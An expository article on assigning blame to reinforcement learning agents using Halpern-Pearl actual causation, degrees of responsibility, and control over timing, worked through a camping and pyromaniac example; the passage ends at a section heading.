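# Assigning blame to reinforcement learning agents: actual causation and control over timing

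## The question of blame and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent acts over many steps, and people and accidents also change its surroundings, so it can be hard to tell whether the agent is to blame when something goes wrong. Computer scientists have drawn on philosophy and law to define cause and blame precisely enough for a program to compute them. For example, Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, proposed an agent that calculates its own blame for a bad outcome while it learns and loses reward in proportion.

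### The camping example

Herlau explains the proposal with an invented case. Albert is camping in a dry forest and wants to light a fire. He can camp at a safe place or at an unsafe one that is easier to reach, but his fire will burn the forest down if he lights it at the unsafe place. A pyromaniac is also on the loose and will burn the forest down whatever Albert does. Herlau judges that Albert still deserves blame if he camps at the unsafe place, and intends the case to challenge simple consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong.

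A learning agent in Albert's place receives a reward of 10 for camping safely, 20 for camping unsafely (which takes less effort) and −100 if the forest burns. The table gives the totals. Its last column applies the same rewards to a forest with no pyromaniac, a comparison that Herlau does not make.

| Agent's choice | Reward for camping | Total with the pyromaniac | Total without the pyromaniac |
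|---|---|---|---|
| No camping | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Safe camping | 10 | −90 | 10 |
| Unsafe camping | 20 | −80 | −80 |

An agent that maximises its total reward learns to camp unsafely, which starts the fire. A heavier penalty would not help, because all three totals include the −100, and changing it to −1,000 would leave the choices in the same order. In the forest without a pyromaniac, safe camping earns 90 points more under the same rewards. The reward function is therefore adequate unless somebody else will do the damage anyway, in which case the agent loses nothing by doing it first.

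A designer could repair this case by hand, for instance by subtracting 50 points for the unsafe site. Herlau concedes this, since the proposed method also changes the reward, but argues that the change should come from applying an explicit definition of cause to a causal model of the situation. A hand-made penalty requires the designer to know beforehand which action is bad.

### How the agent learns

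In the standard description of such a task, the agent observes the state of its surroundings at each step, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and enters a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. In the camping example, the state might record whether the agent has made camp and what the pyromaniac has done so far. If the probability of each new state depends only on the last state and action, the task is a Markov decision process. This condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because one can always enlarge the state to include any part of the past that still matters (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

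Many tasks come in episodes, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards over the episode, often with a discount: a reward that arrives *k* steps later is multiplied by γ^*k*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The camping totals above use no discount, and a discount can change them. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a fire at the unsafe site breaks out at once. If the pyromaniac takes eleven steps or more to strike, the later fire lowers the agent's total by less than 90 points, and safe camping gives a slightly higher total. The agent would then behave well only when the pyromaniac is slow, which is not the intended distinction.

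Herlau builds on Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action: an estimate of the total reward to come if the agent takes that action in that state and chooses as well as possible from then on. After every step the algorithm moves the relevant number part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. In symbols,

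*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ],

where *s* and *a* are the state and action, *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent goes on trying every action in every state and η shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the true values, as Murphy notes. Nothing in the formula records who lit the fire. A penalty of −100 enters the table in the same way whether the agent or the pyromaniac earned it, so any distinction between them has to be in the reward before the algorithm receives it.

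### Causal models and the but-for test

A structural causal model supplies the missing information. It is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from other variables and from factors outside the model. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) introduces the idea with a forest fire, in which lightning may strike (*L* = 1) and an arsonist may drop a match (*MD* = 1). If either is enough to start a fire, the equation for the fire is *FF* = max(*L*, *MD*). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is *FF* = min(*L*, *MD*). The equations work in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. Lightning makes the forest burn, but setting the forest alight by some other means does not make lightning strike.

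The camping model is similar. The variable *A* is 0 if the agent does not camp, 1 if it camps safely and 2 if it camps unsafely. *P* is 1 if the pyromaniac starts a fire. *F* is 1 if the forest burns, which happens if *A* = 2 or *P* = 1. (Herlau adds a variable for how hard the campfire is to set up, which the analysis does not need.) Two outside factors determine what the agent and the pyromaniac do. The context is the values of all the outside factors, and once it is fixed, every variable has exactly one value, provided that the equations are not circular. Chance is also part of the context. Halpern prefers this to putting probabilities in the equations, which would make the definition of a cause much more complicated.

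An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged, which gives a definite meaning to questions about what would have happened. In the context where the agent camps unsafely and the pyromaniac strikes, we can find what would have happened if the agent had camped safely by setting *A* to 1, keeping *P* at 1 and solving the equations again. In the new solution, the forest still burns.

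This calculation is the but-for test, under which an action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred had the action been different. The idea goes back at least to David Hume in 1748, and Halpern describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in legal injury cases. In the camping example, it gives the absurd result that the forest burned down without a cause. The forest would have burned without the agent's unsafe fire, so that fire is not a cause, and it would also have burned without the pyromaniac, so the pyromaniac is not a cause either.

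Philosophers distinguish this kind of failure, overdetermination, from pre-emption, where one process causes an outcome that another would otherwise have caused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates pre-emption with two assassins. The first shoots a dictator dead, and the second, who has also taken aim, sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. He would have fired if she had not, so the but-for test does not count her shot as a cause, even though it killed the dictator. The camping story is a case of overdetermination if the two fires count as simultaneous, but it looks more like pre-emption if the agent's fire leaves the pyromaniac nothing to burn. Herlau deals with the problem by adopting one of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definitions, known as the HP definitions. It applies the but-for test while holding certain other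 variables at chosen values.

The result of any of these tests depends on the model used. Halpern observes that if a model has no variable for unattended campfires, an unattended campfire can't be a cause of the fire in that model. He considers this an advantage, because disputes about causes become disputes about which model describes the world better, which is often what people in court are arguing about. This dependence is more awkward when an agent computes its own blame. Herlau assumes that the structure of the model is given, so whoever writes the model decides in advance what the agent can be blamed for.

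### General and actual causation

"Does smoking cause cancer?" is a question about general causation, the tendency of one kind of event to bring about another. "Did Bob's smoking cause his lung cancer?" is a question about actual causation, which concerns particular events on one occasion. The answers can differ, since smoking causes cancer in general but Bob's tumour may have come from asbestos. *Type and Token Causality*, a short explainer, notes that general claims are useful for prediction, while claims of actual causation concern something that has already happened, as inquiries into blame do.

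Reinforcement learning mostly uses general quantities. The numbers in a Q-learning table, for example, estimate what tends to follow an action over many episodes. We can learn from them that unsafe camping usually ends in a fire, but not whether the agent's camp caused the fire in a particular episode. Herlau therefore chooses actual causation, arguing that moral dilemmas always require a decision about a specific situation.

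The theory of actual causation is less settled than that of general causation. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), every existing framework defines general causation precisely, but a universal mathematical definition of actual causation has been hard to find, and some authors now argue that there are several legitimate notions rather than one. Others think the difficulty has been overstated. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) argues that something very close to the plain but-for test is enough, provided the model describes actions and their order in enough detail.

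### Cause, responsibility and blame

Under the HP definitions, causation is all or nothing, which is too coarse for many purposes. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory, just as each of the six winning voters is when the result is 6–5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a degree of responsibility to distinguish these cases. It equals 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on the act. At 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. At 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so the degree is 1. In the camping example, one change, removing the pyromaniac, makes the fire depend on where the agent camps, so the agent's degree of responsibility for a fire at the unsafe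 site is 1/2.

Blame also depends on what the agent knew. A doctor may be fully responsible for a patient's death but not to blame for it if he gave the patient a drug without knowing that it was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. (A court might ask instead what he ought to have known.) Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame, roughly, as the degree of responsibility that the agent should expect to have, given its information before it acts. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

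The same calculation works for the camper. Suppose the agent thinks a pyromaniac is as likely to be present as not. If it camps unsafely, its degree of responsibility is 1/2 if a pyromaniac is present and 1 if not, so its degree of blame is 3/4. It is a little odd that the possibility of a pyromaniac makes the camper less blameworthy, and this is one place where a measure designed for votes suits the forest example poorly. Chockler and Halpern did not offer it as a measure of moral guilt. Their definitions leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives open to it, and they think a moral judgment needs both. To judge Truman's decision to drop the atomic bombs, for example, one has to ask what else he could have done and what would have happened as a result.

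Herlau uses "blame" in yet another sense, to mean how far the agent controlled a cause of the outcome. Alternatives are central to this sense because control depends on what the agent could have done instead.

### One principle and two questions

Herlau wants the agent to follow the principle that it is to blame for the outcomes of events it causes, and for no others. Herlau does not claim that this is a complete morality, and describes the resulting view of blame as rudimentary compared with those of philosophers. If the method works as intended, the agent receives the full penalty for a fire it lights and no penalty for a fire the pyromaniac lights. Its totals become 0 for not camping, 10 for safe camping and −80 for unsafe camping, the same as in the forest without a pyromaniac, so safe camping is the best choice again. Researchers are still studying agents that weigh reward against responsibility.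 *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers cases where several such agents bring about an outcome together.

To apply the principle after a fire, the agent first has to determine whether its action was a cause. Under the HP definition, unsafe camping is a cause even though the pyromaniac would have burnt the forest anyway. But the definition includes every cause, including the pyromaniac's act, which the agent should not be blamed for. The agent therefore also has to determine, for each cause, whether it could have changed the timing of that cause.

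Herlau bases the score on timing because the probability of an event can understate or overstate an agent's control over it. Given enough time, even careful campers might burn the forest down, and the probability of a fire would then be the same however the agent behaved, although unsafe camping would still hasten it. With the pyromaniac, a measure based on probability would overstate the agent's control. An agent that burns the forest first ends the episode before the pyromaniac can strike, which lowers the probability of the pyromaniac's act even though the agent cannot influence that person. Herlau's score instead compares how soon a cause is likely to occur after the action taken with how long the agent could have put it off.

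## Testing whether an action was an actual cause

### Where the but-for test breaks down

The but-for test fails both when two people burn the forest at the same moment and when a second assassin stands ready to replace the first. Philosophers have had more success with the second case. David Lewis, who published the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973, looked for a chain of events from cause to effect in which each event depends on the one before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the first assassin's bullet would not have been in the air if she had not taken aim, and the dictator would not have died if that bullet had vanished in flight, because by then the second assassin had decided not to fire. A chain therefore leads from the first assassin's aim to the death, and no such chain starts with the second assassin.

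This solution fails if the backup goes ahead. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If her rock had vanished in flight, Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so the chain breaks in the middle. Most people would still say that Suzy broke the bottle.

Lewis did not think simultaneous causes were a fair test of a theory of causation, because people have no clear judgements about them. Unlike a philosopher, the designer of a learning agent cannot leave such cases open, because the designer has to decide whether the agent loses reward.

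### The three HP definitions

Halpern and Pearl published their original definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares the two and proposes a third. All three apply to a given model and context. An event *X* = *x*, where *X* may stand for several variables at once, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets these conditions:

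- AC1: *X* = *x* and φ both actually occur.
- AC2: φ depends on *X* = *x* under some permitted contingency.
- AC3: no smaller part of *X* = *x* meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette is a cause of a fire, then so is dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing.

The versions differ only in AC2. A contingency consists of a set *W* of other variables and the values *w* at which we hold them. Square brackets list the variables that we set by intervention, and the statement after the brackets describes what would then be true. The original AC2 has two parts:

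(a) for some alternative value *x*′, [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] φ is false;

(b) [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*, *Z*′ ← *z*] φ is true for every subset *Z*′ of the variables outside *W*, where *z* stands for their actual values.

Part (a) is the but-for test, applied in a contingency, a situation that may differ from the real one. By itself, it counts too many things as causes. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would have depended on Billy's throw, so part (a) would count his throw as a cause. Part (b) requires the suspected cause to still produce the outcome in the contingency when we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we restore that fact while Suzy does not throw, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw fails part (b).

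The updated version strengthens part (b) by requiring that the outcome still occur when we apply only some of the changes in the contingency. A counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl prompted this revision. In it, one man loads a gun for a second man, who does not shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the original version, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not. Under the updated version, loading it is not a cause, because if we change only the third man's action, the prisoner lives even though the first man loaded the gun.

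The modified version of 2015 is simpler. It lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. Part (b) is then unnecessary, because restoring *X* to its actual value just reproduces what happened. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it and remove her throw, and the bottle stays intact. No fact that we could hold fixed would make the bottle's breaking depend on Billy's throw.

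Any single event that passes the plain but-for test is a cause under all three versions. Halpern proves that any event that belongs to a cause under the modified version is a cause by itself under both older versions, so the older versions can differ from it only by counting additional events as causes.

### The camping example under each version

Suppose the agent camps unsafely and the pyromaniac also lights a fire, so *A* = 2, *P* = 1 and *F* = 1. The forest burns if *A* = 2 or *P* = 1.

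To test the agent's act under the updated version, we can choose the contingency in which the pyromaniac does nothing. If the agent then camps safely, the forest survives: [*A* ← 1, *P* ← 0] *F* = 0. If it camps unsafely, the forest burns, whether we keep *P* at 0 or return it to 1. The agent's act is therefore a cause. The same argument works for the pyromaniac if we choose the contingency in which the agent camps safely. Each act is a cause by itself. The original version gives the same result, which Herlau also reports.

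Under the modified version, we can only hold *P* at 1, not suppose that the pyromaniac stayed at home. The forest then burns wherever the agent camps: [*A* ← 1, *P* ← 1] *F* = 1. The agent's act is therefore not a cause, and neither is the pyromaniac's, for the same reason. But if we change both acts at once, the forest survives. Since neither act passes the test alone, the pair also meets the minimality condition, and "the agent camped unsafely and the pyromaniac lit a fire" is the only cause.

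Halpern calls each act "part of a cause" and suggests that such parts correspond to causes in the older versions. He sees it as an advantage that the modified version distinguishes this forest from a wetter one that burns only if both people light fires. In the wetter forest, each act passes the but-for test, so each is a cause under every version. The older versions therefore list the same causes for both forests.

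The three versions agree again if one fire clearly comes first. Suppose the forest has already burned down when the pyromaniac arrives with a match. We can add a variable *G*, which is 1 if the agent's fire burns the forest, and a variable *H*, which is 1 if the pyromaniac's fire burns it. *H* can be 1 only if *G* is 0. These equations have the same form as those for Suzy and Billy, so under all three versions the agent's act is a cause and the pyromaniac's is not.

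### Does the choice of definition matter?

Herlau says that the rest of the method applies equally to other definitions of cause and calls the practical differences between definitions "minute". Halpern concludes from his own comparison that "small changes can have significant effects", and the camping example supports his conclusion.

Herlau's method lists all the actual causes of the fire, scores the agent's blame for each, and multiplies the penalty by the largest score. Under the older versions, the list contains the agent's own act, which the agent could have avoided. Under the modified version, it contains only the pair. The score would then have to measure how soon both events happen, and that depends partly on the pyromaniac's speed, which the agent can't influence. A program that tested only one variable at a time under this version would find no cause at all, so the agent could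 burn the forest without a penalty.

This difference disappears in an episode that ends with the first fire, as Herlau's does. If the agent's fire comes first, the pyromaniac's variable keeps its default value of 0, and the agent's act passes the plain but-for test. Herlau's remark is therefore harmless in that setting, but it is wrong about the example that introduces the definition, where both fires occur.

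The definition that Herlau prints also has the original part (b), without the 2005 correction. In a case with the same structure as the unused gun, the agent leaves matches at its camp, a visitor does not touch them, and the pyromaniac burns the forest with a lighter. Under the printed definition, leaving the matches is a cause of the fire, because the fire would have depended on them if the visitor had used them and the pyromaniac had stayed away. The agent could easily have taken the matches with it, so it would lose reward for a fire to which it contributed nothing. This violates Herlau's own principle, and either later version of the definition would prevent it.

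The updated version also has odd results, including one that Halpern credits to Jonathan Livengood. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory. But if a third candidate stands and receives no votes, those two people become causes under both older versions. This is because if eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, the result would have been 9–2–8, and one of the two switching to the third candidate as well would have produced a tie. The modified version does not allow the supposition that the eight voted differently. If a committee of software agents voted for a harmful decision in the same way, the updated version would count the agents that opposed it as causes of the harm.

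### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern based their degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), on the original version. Here *k* is the smallest number of variables whose values differ from their actual values in a contingency that satisfies AC2.

When both fires burn at once, the agent's degree is 1/2 because the contingency changes only *P*, so *k* = 1. The pyromaniac's degree is also 1/2, because the one necessary change is moving the agent to the safe site. Under the modified version, neither act is a separate cause, so we can't apply the formula to either one directly, but if we count the other act as the necessary change, we get the same number.

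The degrees are not shares of a fixed total, even though the two halves happen to add up to 1. In the wetter forest, where the fire needs both acts, each person has a degree of 1. The degree measures redundancy, which suits engineering well. Chockler and Halpern point out that if a component has a degree of 1/3 for the working of a system, the system can survive two simultaneous failures.

The result changes if the agent's fire comes first. We can then keep two facts fixed, that the pyromaniac dropped a match (*P* = 1) and that it burned nothing (*H* = 0), and remove only the agent's fire. The forest survives without a change to any other variable, so *k* = 0 and the agent's degree of responsibility is 1. Chockler and Halpern calculate 1 for Suzy in the same way, but they are uneasy about it because the contingency requires Billy's accurate throw to miss. If we disallow that contingency,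 we have to suppose that Billy does not throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. Similarly, the agent's degree is 1 if we accept a contingency in which the pyromaniac's match burns nothing in a dry, intact forest, and 1/2 if we don't.

Some evidence suggests that the measure matches ordinary judgements. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups of people played a game that involved counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how participants assigned responsibility to group members better than a simple counterfactual model did, and better than a model based only on how far each person's count was from the truth. The experiment concerned shared failures in a team, so the result may not carry over to cases like the pyromaniac, where the parties are unconnected.

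### The cost of finding causes

Searching for a contingency can take a long time. Under the modified version, each variable outside the suspected cause can be either frozen or free, so every additional variable doubles the number of possibilities. The problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

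Halpern's proof for the modified version starts with any logical formula whose variables, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, can each be 0 or 1. He builds a model in which these variables all copy a switch, *X*₀, and the outcome *Y* is 1 if the switch is on and the formula is true, and 0 otherwise. The switch is off, so everything is 0, and we want to know whether the switch being off is a cause of *Y* = 0. If we turn it on, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ all become 1, except those we freeze at 0. By choosing which ones to freeze, we can produce any combination of values. The switch being off is therefore a cause exactly when some combination makes the formula true, and deciding whether one exists is a classic NP-complete problem.

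If the suspected cause consists of several variables, we also need a separate search to show that no smaller set of them would suffice. The older versions are harder to check because part (b) adds a condition about every subset of variables to the search for a contingency. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) proves that, for the updated version, this extra difficulty remains even if every variable has only two values. These results describe the worst case. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) finds similar complexity for a causal definition of harm but suggests that it is unlikely to be a major obstacle in practice.

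Testing a cause is much easier in some models than in the worst case. Engineers use fault trees to show how component failures combine, through "and" and "or" gates, into the failure of a whole system. The simplest camping model is a fault tree with one "or" gate. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that testing a cause in a fault tree takes polynomial time under the modified version, but is still NP-complete under the other two.

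In trees that contain only "and" and "or" gates, removing one failure can never produce another. Freezing other events at their actual values therefore never helps to prevent the outcome, so there is no need to search for a contingency. To test a set of suspected events, we remove them together and check that the outcome disappears. We then put them back one at a time and check that each brings the outcome back. The model in which the agent's fire comes first is not such a tree, because there the pyromaniac's fire burns the forest only if the agent's fire has *not* done so.

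Herlau's method takes the largest blame score over all the causes, so it needs an algorithm that finds every cause. If the algorithm returned only the pyromaniac's act, the method would not blame the agent. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first algorithm that provably lists every actual cause and nothing else. It uses the modified version and works backwards from the outcome.

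For the camping example, the algorithm first computes the combinations of values that would have left the forest standing, which are those where the agent does not camp unsafely and the pyromaniac does nothing. It then starts from *F* and repeatedly either keeps a variable or replaces it with its direct causes. This gives the sets {*A*, *P*}, {*A*} and {*P*}, which make up the witness map. For each set, the algorithm tries every way of dividing the variables into a suspected cause, which may change, and a contingency, which keeps its actual values. For each division, it looks up whether any of the combinations computed in the first step fits. Here, only the division that allows both *A* and *P* to change succeeds, so the algorithm returns the pair. In larger models, it then discards any candidate that contains a smaller one.

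With the lookup, the algorithm doesn't have to try alternative values one by one, but it can still need up to 3^*a* lookups, where *a* is the number of variables that influence the outcome. This is because each variable can belong to the cause, to the contingency or to neither. With 14 such variables, that is about 4.8 million lookups. Woydt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 390 random models with 3 to 15 two-valued variables, using a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. It finished every time and was typically more than ten times as fast as brute force. With 16 variables it ran out of memory, and a larger computer would not help much, since each new variable doubles the number of combinations to store. This limit is ample for the camping example but very low for an agent whose causal model has a variable for every step of a long episode.

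Approximate methods can handle larger and more varied models. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) offers a polynomial-time search with adjustable precision that also handles models with chance and variables that take many values. Woydt and colleagues object that the search isn't guaranteed to return only genuine causes or to find all of them. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with random sampling of contingencies and estimates how often the outcome depends on the suspected cause, which gives a graded score. The score agreed with exact actual causation in all ten checks on a small artificial model, including cases of overdetermination and pre-emption. Sampling may miss the dependence if very few contingencies reveal it, and Urbaniak and colleagues concede that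 in the worst case the method can take as much computation as an exhaustive search.

### The choice of variables

Critics object that the verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern illustrates this with a case involving lightning and an arsonist, which also applies to the camping example. The table shows what happens when the agent and the pyromaniac both light fires and the model records different details about how the forest burned. The third row mirrors the second and is not in Halpern's paper.

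| What the model records besides the two acts and the fire | Causes under the updated version | Causes under the modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each act | Only the pair |
| Whether the pyromaniac burned the forest without the agent | The agent's act | The agent's act |
| Whether the agent burned the forest without the pyromaniac | The pyromaniac's act | The pyromaniac's act |
| Whether the agent alone, the pyromaniac alone or both burned it | Each act | Each act |

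The two people behave the same way in both rows. Halpern regards this flexibility as a strength. He argues that a modeller who includes variables for how the fire came about evidently cares about that, so the verdict should reflect it. In the second row, the modeller cares only whether the fire was due to the agent.

This defence is hard to accept for the second and third rows. The equations in the second row are equivalent to those for a forest that the agent's fire reaches first, so the extra variable gives the agent's fire priority even if the two fires were simultaneous. The third row gives priority to the pyromaniac's fire, which clears the agent completely. A learning agent cannot dispute its model as the parties to a court case can, so adding one apparently harmless variable could lead it to learn that burning the forest carries no penalty.

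The result can also depend on which values each variable can take. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, a second dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified version, only the first company is a cause. Under the updated version, the second is also a cause if the first could have dumped, for example, 50 kilograms, but not if it could only have dumped 100 or nothing. It seems wrong for the second company's guilt to depend on which other amounts the first could have dumped. Halpern suggests that degrees of responsibility and blame may handle the case better than a yes-or-no definition, since the second company can bear some blame even when it is not a cause, if it was uncertain how much the first would dump.

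### What counts as normal

In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) accepts that equations alone are not enough and adds assumptions about what normally happens. Under a rule he later developed with Christopher Hitchcock, we ignore any contingency less normal than what actually happened.

The rule works well in a simple railway case. An engineer switches a train from the left track to the right. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have done anyway. If the model records whether each track is blocked, her action counts as a cause of the arrival under the older versions, because it would have mattered if the left track had been blocked. A blocked track is less normal than a clear one, so the rule removes this verdict. But Schumacher pointed out that the rule does not help if both tracks are blocked and the train never arrives. Under the older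 versions, her action then counts as a cause of the train not arriving, because it would have mattered if the left track had been clear. The rule does not exclude that possibility, since a clear track is normal.

The modified version gets both cases right without the rule, since it does not let us change the state of the tracks. It has a problem if the model instead records which track the train took. We can then hold fixed the fact that the train did not take the left track, leave the switch set to the left, and conclude that the train would never have arrived. Halpern appeals to normality here, because a train that ignores the switch is abnormal.

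This reply creates a problem for the camping example. When the agent's fire comes first, the modified version counts the agent as a cause only if we hold fixed the fact that the pyromaniac's fire burned nothing. We then have to imagine that the agent camps safely and the pyromaniac lights a fire in a dry forest, but the forest doesn't burn. That seems about as abnormal as a train that ignores the switch. If we exclude this contingency, the modified version has no other to use, and the agent no longer counts as a cause of a fire that it started alone. The updated version avoids this problem because it allows a contingency with no pyromaniac, which is entirely normal.

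Abnormal contingencies sometimes give the answer we want. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Neither her sex nor her credit passes the but-for test, because she would have failed the check as a man, and better credit would not have helped her as a woman. Under the modified version, her sex correctly counts as the cause, because the test holds fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check. But a man with bad credit who does not fail the check would be abnormal at this bank, so a strict rule against abnormal contingencies would exclude this case.

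Urbaniak and colleagues prefer to give unlikely contingencies less weight instead of banning them. In their example, one person drops a match beside a fuel pump, and another drops one far away, where it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel that then runs to the petrol station. Both cause a fire, but the second person gets a lower score because that fire depends on a freak event. Similarly, the agent that burned the forest first could remain a cause with a reduced score. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and for a learning agent that choice would directly affect the size of the penalty.

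## Turning a run of the agent into a causal model

The HP definitions apply to a finished situation in which every variable has a value. A learning agent produces a run, which is a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and at step 3 nobody knows what the pyromaniac will do at step 9. An analyst therefore has to turn the run into variables before testing for causes. Herlau uses a few variables that summarise the whole episode. Other researchers give every step its own variables, which preserves the order of events but makes the model much larger and depends on assumptions about chance that data can't test.

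### A model that summarises the episode

Herlau keeps the small camping model and fills it in as the episode goes along. Each outside factor has a default value before the first step, at a notional time −1. At every step, a function *h*, which the designer supplies, reads a value for the factor from the current state *s*ₜ. As soon as that value differs from the default, the factor takes it and keeps it for the rest of the episode. In symbols,

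*u*(*t*) = *u*(*t* − 1) if *u*(*t* − 1) ≠ *u*(−1), and otherwise *u*(*t*) = *h*(*s*ₜ).

The causal model uses each factor's value at the last step. In the camping example, the factors for the agent and the pyromaniac both default to 0. If the agent camps unsafely at step 3, its factor changes to 2 and stays there, so *A* = 2 when the test for causes begins.

Herlau defends this rule by arguing that the usual stories about causation already work this way. A runaway trolley takes time to roll down its track and hit someone, but the facts have settled by the time we ask what caused the death. Herlau also points to reward machines, which track a few high-level events during a run and assign rewards based on them. Designers of reward machines must also specify which states count as which events, and this is often easy.

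The rule discards some important information. Suppose the agent camps safely at step 2, moves to the unsafe site at step 6 and burns the forest down. The agent's factor took the value 1 at step 2 and cannot change again, so *A* = 1. If the pyromaniac has done nothing, the equation for the fire gives *F* = 0, although the forest has burned. A designer who notices the problem can prevent it by giving each site its own variable or by allowing the agent to camp only once.

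The default value *P* = 0 can also mean either that the agent's fire ended the episode before the pyromaniac could act or that the pyromaniac would never have come. When we ask what would have happened if the agent had camped safely, we set *A* to 1 and leave *P* at 0, so the forest survives in the model. This contradicts the story, in which the pyromaniac will always burn the forest down. In Herlau's experiment, the pyromaniac strikes with probability 0.1 at each step, so the chance that the forest would have lasted another 50 steps is about 0.5%.

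It is still correct that the agent's fire was a cause. But anyone who used the model to estimate how much harm the agent did would overestimate it, because in the model the forest would otherwise have stood indefinitely, whereas the fire actually came roughly ten steps early. Herlau corrects for the early end of the episode in the blame score, not in the causal model.

### A variable for every step

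In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018), Lars Buesing and colleagues wrote an agent's whole decision process as a structural causal model. They used it to train agents on what would have happened in past episodes if they had acted differently. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic extended the idea to several agents that each see only part of the state, and used it to look for actual causes.

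Their model has these variables at each step *t*, with a separate observation, information state and action for each agent:

- the state, *S*ₜ = *g*(*S*ₜ₋₁, *A*ₜ₋₁, *U*);
- what the agent observes, *O*ₜ = *g*(*S*ₜ, *U*);
- the agent's information state, which is what it knows or remembers when it chooses, *I*ₜ = *g*(*I*ₜ₋₁, *A*ₜ₋₁, *O*ₜ, *U*);
- the agent's action, *A*ₜ = *g*(*I*ₜ, *U*).

Each variable has its own function *g* and its own random quantity *U*, called noise. The agent's policy is the function in the last line. The noise values together make up the context, so fixing them determines the whole run.

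To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently at step 3, we intervene on that action and solve the model again with the same noise. Later states may change, and so may later actions, because the agents respond to new circumstances according to their policies. We can't use a fresh simulation from step 3 for this, because it would draw new noise and so show what usually happens rather than what would have happened in this run.

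In the camping example, suppose the noise at each step is a number between 0 and 1, and the pyromaniac strikes whenever that number is below 0.1. Suppose also that the agent burns the forest at step 3, and the next number below 0.1 comes at step 9. If we replay the run with the same noise but safe camping, the forest burns at step 9. The agent's choice is therefore a but-for cause of the forest burning at step 3, but not of the forest having burned by step 20. The small model leaves out when the forest burns, so it doesn't distinguish these two effects.

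In practice, nobody observes the noise at step 9 because the forest is gone by then, so we can only calculate probabilities. The chance of at least one strike between steps 4 and 20 is about 83%, so there is a 17% chance that the agent's choice was a but-for cause of the forest having burned by step 20. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the noise and the agents' policies are known, and they accept that a practical method would have to work without either assumption.

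The unrolled model is also large. With one agent and 50 steps it has about 200 variables, and the exact algorithm of Woydt and colleagues ran out of memory at 16. Triantafyllou and colleagues reduce the search by allowing only actions to be causes or contingencies, and in their experiments they consider at most four actions at a time.

This restriction causes a problem in the case of Suzy and Billy. The fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle is part of the state and not an action, so we can no longer use it as a contingency. If the outcome is that the bottle ends up broken, the only remaining cause is the two throws together. Suzy's throw is a cause by itself only if we define the outcome as the bottle breaking at the moment her rock arrived.

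### Several models for the same data

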